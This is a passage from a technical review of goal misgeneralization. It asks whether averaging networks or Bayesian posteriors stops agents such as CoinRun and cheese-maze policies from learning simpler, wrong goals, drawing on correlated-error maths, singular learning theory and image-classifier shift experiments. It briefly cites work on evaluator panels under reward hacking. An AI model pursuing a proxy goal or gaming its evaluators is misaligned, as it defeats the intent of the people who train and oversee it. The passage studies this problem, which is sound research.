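Adding a poor network can also make the average worse. With $p=0.9$, a network with 5 invariant and 20 fragile features has $t=1.57$. If it is averaged with a second network that has 20 different fragile features and no invariant ones, the ratio falls to 1.42. If the second network also has one invariant feature, the ratio is 1.58, barely better than the first network alone. So besides being diverse, the added networks need to have learned something that still works in the new situation.

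The model takes the features each network learns as given, so it doesn't predict how much those features overlap in real networks. As evidence that networks learn different features, Lin and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), which found that ten independently trained networks of the same design recognized cars in different ways. That is encouraging, but a car has many identifying parts, and a training set may not offer so many alternatives. Networks also tend to learn simple features over complex ones, so they could all learn the same feature.

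### The variance of correlated errors

A more general formula gives the same result without any assumptions about features. Suppose $M$ models make errors $e_1,\dots,e_M$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is $1/M^2$ times the sum of all the covariances. As *Hear Both Sides* (2026) sets out in an appendix, $M$ of these are each model's covariance with itself, which is $\sigma^2$, and the other $M(M-1)$ are $\rho\sigma^2$. Therefore

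$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is $0.8+0.2/10=0.82$ times that of one model. With uncorrelated errors, it would be 0.1 times. Tumer and Ghosh (1999), in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, derived the corresponding result for classifiers and also found no improvement from combining when the correlation is 1.

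Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of models:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.8 reduces variance as much as averaging 1.22 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above $1/\rho=1.25$. The first few models therefore provide most of the benefit. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), which applies the formula to forecasts of stock returns, gives the reduction in variance from adding one more model to $M$ models as $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/\big(M(M+1)\big)$. At a correlation of 0.8, the second model removes 10% of the original variance and the eleventh removes less than 0.2%.

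In the model of Lin and colleagues, the overlap $r$ plays exactly the role of $\rho$. If every pair among $M$ networks shares a fraction $r$ of its fragile features, the calculation above extends to

$$t_{\text{avg}}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{\,r+(1-r)/M\,}}$$

and the expression under the root is the variance formula with $r$ in place of $\rho$. Two networks that rely on the same fragile features make correlated errors, because the same broken link misleads both.

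A mistake that every training run makes is worse still. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a standard decomposition of the expected squared error of an ensemble:

$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

The bias is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction of all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The variance and covariance describe how the networks differ from that mean. An ensemble has the same bias as its members, whatever $M$ is. If every run makes the same mistake, the variance and covariance are zero, and averaging the runs does not reduce the error.

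Ramé and colleagues argue that variance dominates when the test inputs look unfamiliar but relate to the labels as they did in training, and that bias dominates when that relation changes. Averaging failed on their example of the second case, ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour goes with one label in training and the opposite label at test time.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, say that averaging reduces the risk of failures caused by bias. The disagreement is mostly about words, because they call any reliance on fragile features a bias, even if only one network has it. In the decomposition above, a fragile feature that only some runs learn contributes to the variance, which averaging reduces, while one that every run learns contributes to the bias.

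It would help to be able to tell these cases apart by looking at how much the networks disagree, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot work. They study panels of models that score the output of other models. Write each error as $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

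Disagreement among the models depends only on $u$, but for a large panel nearly all the error left after averaging is $c$. We cannot infer $c$ from the scores, because they would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by that amount. If ten models agree, they may all be right or may all share a mistake, and telling which requires information from outside the panel or a further assumption.

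### A test with coloured digits

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a version of a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each image contains a digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch has its own fixed colour for each digit. For example, the first patch is always white and the second always yellow in images of a 5. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, and the 32 patches are the fragile features. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability $p$. For comparison, SingleColorMNIST uses the same colour for all 32 patches, which leaves only one fragile feature.

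The researchers trained small networks from different random initializations and averaged the outputs of pairs of networks, repeating the experiment 20 times. On MultiColorMNIST with $p=0.70$, the two networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 71.8%, and the ensemble reached 78.6%. With $p=0.90$, the networks had 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble had 29.3%. The researchers also blacked out one patch at a time to see how much the prediction changed. Each network relied on a different subset of the patches, and the ensemble relied on more of them.

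A further set of runs used up to 16 networks:

| Networks averaged | 32 fragile features, $p=0.70$ | 32 fragile features, $p=0.90$ | 1 fragile feature, $p=0.70$ | 1 fragile feature, $p=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 33.7% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

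With 32 fragile features, most of the gain from averaging comes from the first four networks, as the variance formula predicts for partly correlated errors. Averaging sixteen networks is no better than using a single network when there is only one fragile feature.

The single-colour accuracies also suggest that those networks learned to read only the colour and ignore the digit's shape, even though the shape was a perfect guide in training too. With ten classes, the colour still matches the digit with probability $1-p+p/10$, which is 37% at $p=0.70$ and 19% at $p=0.90$, and the networks' accuracies are almost exactly the same. An average of such networks can therefore use only the colour.

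The ensemble could achieve its gain on MultiColorMNIST without relying more on the digit's shape. At $p=0.70$, each patch still shows its training colour 37% of the time and each of the other nine colours only 7% of the time, so a network that ignores the shape can still predict the label well by combining many patches. Similarly, in the mathematical model with no invariant features, $t=(1-p)\sqrt{n_s}$, and averaging two networks without overlap still multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt2$.

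Both the model and the experiment assume that a broken link produces a random value. If the fragile features instead pointed to a particular wrong class more often than to the right one, the average lead could be negative. Averaging would then double the deficit while the spread grew by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, so the ensemble would be wrong more often than its members.

### From features to goals

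This work does not involve agents, so applying it to goal misgeneralization is an inference. A proxy goal such as "move right" in CoinRun seems closer to the single-colour case than to the 32 patches. It is a single rule, and CoinRun agents followed it consistently across random seeds, so the model's overlap $r$ is close to 1. There are also signs that a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin. Similarly, the single-colour networks seem to have ignored the digit.

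Averaging should work better when reward correlates with many separate cues and chance decides which ones each agent learns, as with the agents that chose among colour channels. But those cues would also have to fail separately and in different directions. In the dog example, the grass and the fur pointed to different animals, so they could cancel. In CoinRun, moving the coin separates the reward from every rightward proxy goal at once, and all of those goals still lead past the coin, as the different goals of the actor and critic did.

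## When Bayesian learning prefers the simpler, wrong goal

A neural network's prior is implicit in its design and in the distribution from which its random starting weights are drawn. When several goals fit the training data equally well, this prior decides between them, and in most common designs it strongly favours simple functions. Recent theory suggests that a simpler goal's advantage can even grow with more training data.

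### The prior over functions

One can estimate a network's prior over functions by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often each function comes up. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. Some functions came up many times, whereas even one repeat would be very unlikely if all were equally probable. The frequencies fit a curve on which the $r$-th most common function has probability $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$. The most common function therefore appears about once in 89 draws, and if the curve holds for every function, the probabilities span about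 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how far a compression method could shrink a function's list of 128 outputs, and they argue that the probability obeys

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. Roughly speaking, a simple function leaves many weights free to take any value, so a large share of weight settings produces it.

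This bias also affects what networks learn. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained similar networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit perfectly. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the function that an ordinary network learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. A different type of unit and larger random starting weights weakened the bias, but those networks typically learned functions that were too complex, and they did much worse when the correct function was simple. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the functions that fit, did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

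We can't simply remove simplicity bias, because a network needs some preference of this kind to generalize at all. But the strength of the bias depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to common components, such as the ReLU units in most modern networks, and describes designs that weaken or avoid it.

### The local learning coefficient

Counting works for functions with yes-or-no outputs, but a policy gives each move a probability, which changes gradually as the weights change. We therefore need a different way to measure how much of the weight space a solution occupies, and singular learning theory provides one. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. Classical statistics assumes that each setting computes a different function.

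Take a solution $w^*$, meaning a weight setting from which small changes cannot reduce the loss (the training error). Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the local learning coefficient as

$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

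In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient is the number of times the volume of weights within the permitted error halves when we halve that error. If the coefficient is low, many weights can vary without raising the error much, and the solution counts as simple.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $a^2+b^2$. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the area, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $a^2$ instead, $b$ doesn't affect it, and the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the strip by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Daniel Murfet explained to Filan in a 2024 interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that in cases like these $\lambda$ is half the number of squared terms in the loss.

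But $\lambda$ can differ even when the number of weights is the same. A loss of $a^4$ depends on the same single weight as $a^2$, but it is flatter near zero and has $\lambda=\tfrac14$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that a simpler solution is one with a smaller coefficient, which need not mean fewer parameters.

### A posterior over policies

Watanabe's theory deals with models that predict data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend it to agents that learn from reward. In place of the loss, they use the regret $G(w)$, which is the average reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy with weights $w$. After $n$ recorded episodes, the posterior is

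$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. If another policy produced an episode, the estimate reweights it by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. This is not quite Bayes' rule, because a reward is not the probability of an observation. Elliott and colleagues adopt the principle, well known in control theory, that probability should fall exponentially with cost.

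They then ask how much posterior weight lies in a small region around a solution. The negative logarithm of that weight (before normalization) is the free energy, and lower free energy means more weight. For large $n$, it is

$$F_n=nG_n+\lambda\log n+\text{smaller terms}$$

with natural logarithms. The second term comes from the volume of good settings. After $n$ episodes, a setting keeps much of its weight only if its regret exceeds the solution's by no more than about $1/n$. The volume of such settings is roughly $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n$.

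Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that earns more reward. Let $\delta G$ be the extra regret of the simple policy and $\delta\lambda$ the extra complexity of the other. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple policy is

$$\delta\lambda\,\log n-n\,\delta G$$

The simple policy has the advantage at first, but $n$ eventually outgrows $\log n$. The balance changes at a critical number of episodes $n^*$, which satisfies

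$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

A Bayesian learner can therefore give nearly all its weight to a worse policy for a long time and then switch abruptly.

### The cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in an 11-by-11 grid, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for reaching it sooner. The cheese could be anywhere in 60% of the training levels and was in the top-left corner in the rest. The network learned by ordinary gradient training. Because there were only 14,520 possible states, the researchers could calculate the network's regret exactly.

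The agent went through three phases of behaviour. It first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on a shortest route. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose sharply. Over 25 runs, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The researchers chose this mix of levels and this discount rate because the combination gave the highest proportion of runs with two transitions. With some other settings, the agent skipped the corner phase.

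If training stopped in the corner phase, the agent would have the wrong goal of going to the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent never gets past that goal and still goes to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Earlier work on minimax regret training in a similar environment found the same behavior.

We can estimate the scale of $n^*$ from the gap between the first two coefficients, 97.75. Suppose the simpler policy's extra regret is 0.01, a hundredth of the reward for cheese one step away. Then $n^*/\log n^*=9{,}775$, and $n^*$ is about 114,000 episodes. After 50,000 episodes, the complexity term favors the simpler policy by 1,058 and the regret term favors the other policy by 500, so the odds are $e^{558}$ to one for the simpler policy. By 200,000 episodes, the terms are 1,193 and 2,000, and the other policy has almost all the weight.

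The same formula shows how much the result depends on situations that distinguish the goals. Suppose two goals have this gap in complexity, and an agent pursuing the simpler one loses half the reward in levels that distinguish them and none elsewhere.

| Share of levels that distinguish the goals | Extra regret $\delta G$ | Episodes before the posterior switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | about 19,000 |
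| 2% | 0.01 | about 114,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | about 242,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | about 2.9 million |
| 0% | 0 | never |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts for real training. For a policy that is not the best available, the formula holds only if the variance of the regret estimate meets a condition, which Elliott and colleagues say one must check in each case. Still, the table may help explain why an agent, like the one that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, can keep a goal that its training data count slightly against. Elliott and colleagues make a similar argument about reward models that learn to score longer answers higher.

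### When training never separates the goals

In the original CoinRun levels, going to the end and taking the coin earn the same reward, so $\delta G=0$. The regret term then drops out, and the odds in favour of the simpler goal are, to leading order,

$$e^{\delta\lambda\log n}=n^{\delta\lambda}$$

This follows from the free energy formula, and Wang and Murfet state the same result for solutions with equal loss in ordinary prediction. With $\delta\lambda=2$, the odds favor the simpler goal by a million to one at $n=1{,}000$ episodes and by ten billion to one at 100,000. Posterior averaging then makes almost no difference. When the two goals call for different moves, the intended goal would contribute about a millionth of the average prediction in the first case and less in the second.

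In the PAC-Bayes example, by contrast, the odds stayed at 50 to 1 however many levels the agent saw, because each goal was a single candidate with a fixed prior probability. Here each goal corresponds to a region of weight space that includes many near misses. More data rule out more of these, and the region around the more complex solution shrinks faster. So more training data of the same kind would make the posterior average worse.

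The derivation assumes that both policies are optimal in training and that no episode can beat the optimum by luck, which is true of a deterministic game. Both policies then have exactly zero estimated regret, whatever episodes the learner sees. If their regrets were equal but above zero, random differences between the estimates could easily outweigh the complexity term. The derivation also assumes that the two goals occupy separate regions of weight space, each with its own coefficient.

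The coefficients must also come from the same training distribution that we are asking about. The value of 329 for the cheese-seeking policy comes from training in which the cheese moved around. If the cheese is always in the corner, the network's responses to cheese elsewhere don't affect its training loss, so the weights that control those responses are free to vary. A cheese-seeking network might then have a much lower coefficient, and its gap from a corner-seeking network could shrink, vanish or even change sign. Elliott and colleagues report coefficients only for training with moving cheese, so we can't tell from their measurements how large $\delta\lambda$ is when the cheese stays in the corner, which is the case that matters most here. Even a small gap matters, but with $\delta\lambda=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$ the odds would be only 32 to one.

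The formula also leaves out terms that hardly grow with $n$, including the effect of the prior. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay a switch between policies or eliminate it. The same applies to a tie. With $\delta\lambda=2$, a prior would have to favour the intended goal's region by a million to one to restore even odds after 1,000 episodes, and by a hundred million to one after 10,000. As $n$ grows, the posterior therefore eventually favours the wrong goal under any fixed prior that doesn't rule it out, but real training stops at a finite $n$. Murfet told Filan that the prior's contribution was not negligible in his group's small experiments.

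### Does gradient training follow this posterior?

No one has proved that gradient training behaves like Bayesian learning here. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two an open problem, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the theoretical results on the learning coefficient cover only Bayesian methods. This gap matters for single networks and deep ensembles, which come from gradient training, but it doesn't weaken the argument about exact posterior averages, which are Bayesian by definition.

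There is some evidence that gradient training is close to Bayesian learning. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that gradient training finds a function with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. These probabilities correlated strongly across a range of network designs and datasets, though their differences depended on the training settings. In the cheese experiment, the coefficient slowly fell during the last phase of every run, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Gradient training thus seems to drift towards simpler solutions among those with nearly equal regret.

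Wang and Murfet tested a tie more directly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the left-out strings shows which rule it learned. Most of the 100 networks learned to compare the counts, but some learned the nesting rule. The average accuracy on the left-out strings was 31%.

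If these runs were draws from the posterior, and the rules' coefficients differed by even 2, we would expect nearly all the runs to learn the same rule. So either the rules are almost equally complex on these data, or the smaller terms matter a lot, or training doesn't sample from the posterior. In any of these cases, the split helps deep ensembles, because an ensemble of such networks would usually contain both rules, and its members would disagree on the strings that distinguish them. But the average would still favour the count rule, because more of the networks learned it.

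The order in which a network learns things could also matter more than the final balance of regret and complexity, according to a commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online discussion of which goals agents learn by default. If "go right" starts earning reward before the network can recognize a coin, training might settle on it even if the coin-seeking solution is simpler. Murfet likewise thinks the Bayesian comparison is least informative about gradient training when two solutions lie far apart in weight space, because the whole path of training then affects which one the network reaches.

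### Which goal is simpler?

The argument assumes that the wrong goal is the simpler one. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives the usual reasoning for this. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". In the game with apples and shields, "collect shields and apples" seems simpler than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters". A simpler goal should fix fewer of the network's weights and so occupy more of the weight space, which makes it easier for training to find.

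These comparisons are not very convincing. The intended goal in CoinRun is "take the coin", which is no longer than "go to the end". In the flight-booking example, the true and false preferences are both lists of three numbers. The discussion also includes the caveat that a network's weights encode a policy, not a goal, and relies on the intuition that simple goals generally allow simple policies, which may not always be true. In the apples game, "collect apples" is a very simple goal, but an agent that pursues it well has to recognize when shields are worth having.

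How simple a goal sounds in words is a poor guide to which goal Bayesian learning prefers. Murfet told Filan that the complexity in singular learning theory is not description length, and that we don't yet fully know what it is. He compares a solution to a set of instructions, which can be short but useless if they are too fragile to carry out reliably. In an idealized model of computer programs, he found that the learning coefficient depends on robustness to errors as well as length, so a longer program that tolerates mistakes can count as simpler than a short one that doesn't. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues more generally that what counts as simple depends on the language of description, and that choosing a language already builds in assumptions about which solutions are good.

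In some cases, the intended goal is probably the simpler one. In a game with twenty maze layouts, each with the cheese in its own fixed place, an agent could memorize where to go in every layout, but that takes twenty rules, while "go to the cheese" takes one. A preference for simplicity would then favor the goal the designers intended. For a hard task, the wrong goal is more likely to be the simpler one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted solution for decades probably relies on superficial features. We can't tell from published examples of goal misgeneralization how often the wrong goal is simpler, because researchers have little reason to write up an agent that learned the right one.

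One could settle the question for a particular task by training some networks to pursue the intended goal and others to pursue the proxy goal, using extra levels that distinguish the two, and then estimating each network's learning coefficient on the original training levels. Wang and Murfet did something similar with the two bracket rules. They added training strings that both rules classify the same way but that should be harder for a network that checks nesting. The coefficient rose substantially for networks with the nesting rule and hardly changed for the others. When they trained 100 new networks on the modified data, all of them learned to compare counts. Which rule is simpler therefore depends partly on the training data, even when those data never distinguish the rules.

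The coefficient estimates may be too rough for close cases. In 2024, Murfet said that the absolute values for large networks were most likely wrong, though he was more confident about changes over training. In the cheese experiment, coefficients within the later phases had standard deviations of 47 and 85 across runs. Even with 25 runs, the averages are uncertain by about 9 and 17, while a difference of 2 is enough to give one goal odds of a million to one.

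## Experiments with image classifiers under distribution shift

Most experiments on averaging use image classifiers. A classifier doesn't pursue a goal or take a sequence of actions, so it can't misgeneralize a goal in the strict sense. A wrong label also doesn't affect which image comes next, whereas a wrong move in a game affects what the player faces next. The experiments are still useful evidence because an experimenter can choose exactly which features predict the label in training, then make one of them stop predicting it at test time without changing the others. A classifier that still relies on that feature makes a mistake much like that of the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

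### Near-exact posterior averages on shifted images

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came unusually close to an exact posterior average for a modern network by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and records its position at intervals. Each recorded position is a sample, which is one setting of the network's weights. If the simulation runs long enough, the samples follow the posterior distribution, but a single sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. On ordinary test images, the average of the sampled networks beat both single networks and deep ensembles. Under distribution shift, where the test images are distributed differently from the training images, it did surprisingly badly.

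Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried to explain why in a second paper from the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In the most striking case, they trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the posterior average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. On clean photographs, the posterior average was more accurate than the single network by more than 5 percentage points.

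The second team also ran new experiments with smaller networks, comparing posterior averages with single networks and deep ensembles of ten networks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on handwritten digits from MNIST. When they added artificial fog or changed the brightness, one version of the posterior average did no better than random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the posterior averages were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than both the single network and the deep ensemble. Rotating or shifting the digits did much less harm. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to classify photographs from a similar collection, the posterior averages beat the single network but not the deep ensemble.

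### A pixel that is always dark

The explanation starts with pixels near the edge of the MNIST images, which are black in every training example. A unit in the network's first layer receives the input

$$u=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If pixel $k$ is always black, $x_k=0$ and the weight $w_k$ has no effect on any training prediction. The training data are then equally probable whatever $w_k$ is. By Bayes' rule, if the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights,

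$$p(w_k\mid D)=p(w_k)$$

No amount of training data of this kind narrows the range of $w_k$. With the Gaussian prior in the MNIST experiments, each sampled network has a random value of $w_k$, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

Now suppose that fog lights up 100 such pixels, each to a brightness of 1. The unit's input changes by the sum of 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. Averaging over many networks would cancel this noise in a linear model, but with ReLU units part of the error remains however many networks we average. This is because a ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,u)$, which cuts off negative inputs and passes on positive ones. If a unit's input was 0 before the fog, its output rises from 0 to 0.4 on average.

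Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Training with this penalty aims for the single most probable setting of the weights, in which any weight the data don't constrain is zero. The network, or an ensemble of ten such networks, then ignores the pixel when it lights up. Without the penalty, the weight would stay at its random starting value, so the protection comes mainly from weight decay rather than from gradient training itself.

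The same argument applies to any combination of pixels that is constant across the training images, and a version of it holds for convolutional networks, which read an image in small patches. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on directions in which the training images hardly vary. The sampled weights had almost exactly the prior's spread along these directions, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the posterior average but not the single network. The posterior average also did worse than the single network when the training set was very small, since more directions are constant in a small set by chance. With 50 training images, the posterior average reached 53.4% accuracy and the single network 66.4%, and with 1,000 both reached about 90%.

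In the failure described in the previous section, the posterior concentrates on a simple wrong goal, but here it doesn't concentrate at all. In both cases, the prior determines whatever the training data don't. If an agent has only seen the coin by the end wall, any weights that matter only for coins elsewhere are as unconstrained by the data as $w_k$, so an exact posterior average might respond erratically to a moved coin instead of ignoring it.

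### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that narrows the spread of first-layer weights in directions where the training images don't vary. Its covariance matrix is $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels across training images, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The weight of an always-black pixel has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. In most tests, this prior brought the posterior average's performance close to that of deep ensembles, with the largest gains on noisy images and on images from other collections. But the average did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and convolutional networks on MNIST needed a further change of prior.

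Changing the general shape of the prior had much less effect. Izmailov and colleagues tried heavier-tailed priors, which allow more large weights, and none closed the gap. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared four such families on three standard image sets, using approximations to the posterior that need less computation. The choice of family hardly mattered. The approximation method mattered more, and so did the "temperature" $T$, which sharpens the posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$. Sharpening does not always help on shifted images, however. When Izmailov and colleagues set $T=0.01$, accuracy improved on some noisy images and fell on others with changed brightness or added stripes.

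Results also depend on the network. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested small networks on data from regions absent from their training data. Near-exact sampling was relatively robust with ReLU units, but had much larger errors in wide networks with another type of unit. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for unfamiliar inputs. This gave much better uncertainty estimates under shift. A system could use these estimates to detect that it is in a new situation, but not to determine which of two goals was intended.

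### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

An online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the first of the two 2021 papers did not sample the true posterior. A correct sampler spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability, and simple solutions should occupy much larger regions than complex ones. The post suggests that the paper's sampler jumped between regions too readily and so spent too much time in small regions, where solutions generalize badly.

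The evidence for this comes from the paper itself. Izmailov and colleagues ran several independent simulations and compared the variation between them with the variation within each. The predictions agreed well, and 91% of those on CIFAR-10 passed a commonly used threshold. Most weights looked fine too, but some differed greatly between simulations. The researchers acknowledged this imperfect mixing but argued that agreement in predictions matters most. According to the post, however, the posterior is defined over weights, and simulations could agree with each other while all giving the regions the wrong proportions.

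This is a fair objection to treating 44% as the accuracy of the exact average. The post's other claim, that exact Bayesian updating should never do worse than gradient training, holds only when the prior is right and the test data come from the process the model describes. The sampled average did do better on ordinary test images. The dark-pixel argument doesn't depend on the sampler, because the posterior of $w_k$ equals its prior by Bayes' rule. Better sampling might shrink the measured gap, but it couldn't remove this source of error.

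### Networks that use only the simplest feature

A network may come to depend on a single fragile feature that, unlike a dark pixel, carries information in training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (a different Shah from the one behind *Goal Misgeneralization*), built a dataset of stacked pictures in which one class had a handwritten 0 above a car and the other had a 1 above a truck. A network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4% right, so the vehicle alone was nearly enough to tell the classes apart. But when networks of four standard designs were trained on the stacked pictures, all of them used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from a random example had no effect on their outputs, while replacing the digit in the same way reduced their accuracy to chance.

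The same researchers ran a more extreme version with artificial data, in which each feature is a single number. For the simple feature, one threshold separates the two classes. For a complex feature, the values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The trained network separated the classes just as well when all 249 complex features were scrambled, but couldn't separate them at all when the simple one was scrambled. Networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

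In another test, the networks still relied on the simple feature even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. They scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they had apparently memorized many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. If so, little training error remained to lead them to learn a better feature.

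Averaging independently trained networks did not fix this. The ensembles predicted somewhat better but still ignored every complex feature. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture. This would also explain the gains on MultiColorMNIST, which has 32 coloured patches.

Later work has extended the result. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves it for very wide networks with one hidden layer, under some technical conditions, when the features are independent given the label and exactly one of them separates the classes with a single threshold. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks use a few broad, smooth patterns in images of textures even though the many fine-grained ones predict the label better.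 It also cites a calculation for an example of the kind Shah and colleagues used, in which the simple solution fills about a million times as much weight space as the complex one. We would expect this kind of imbalance from the theory in the previous section.

More data can change which feature a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a trade-off between accuracy and complexity similar to the one in the previous section, but measure complexity by description length. Networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from one feature to the next in the predicted order. More data made them more robust when it ruled out a simple shortcut, but it could also lead them to learn complex but unreliable cues.

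### Changing which feature a network learns

The preference for the digit also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used similar collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, with ten classes. Networks with ReLU units relied on the digit and were no more accurate than chance (10%) when only the photograph predicted the label.

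The researchers then replaced the ReLU with an adjustable curve defined by about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on separate validation images. When only the photograph was informative in those images, the process found a curve that steered new networks towards using the photograph. A second curve, tuned on images where only the digit was informative, steered them towards using the digit. The training set was ambiguous in both cases.

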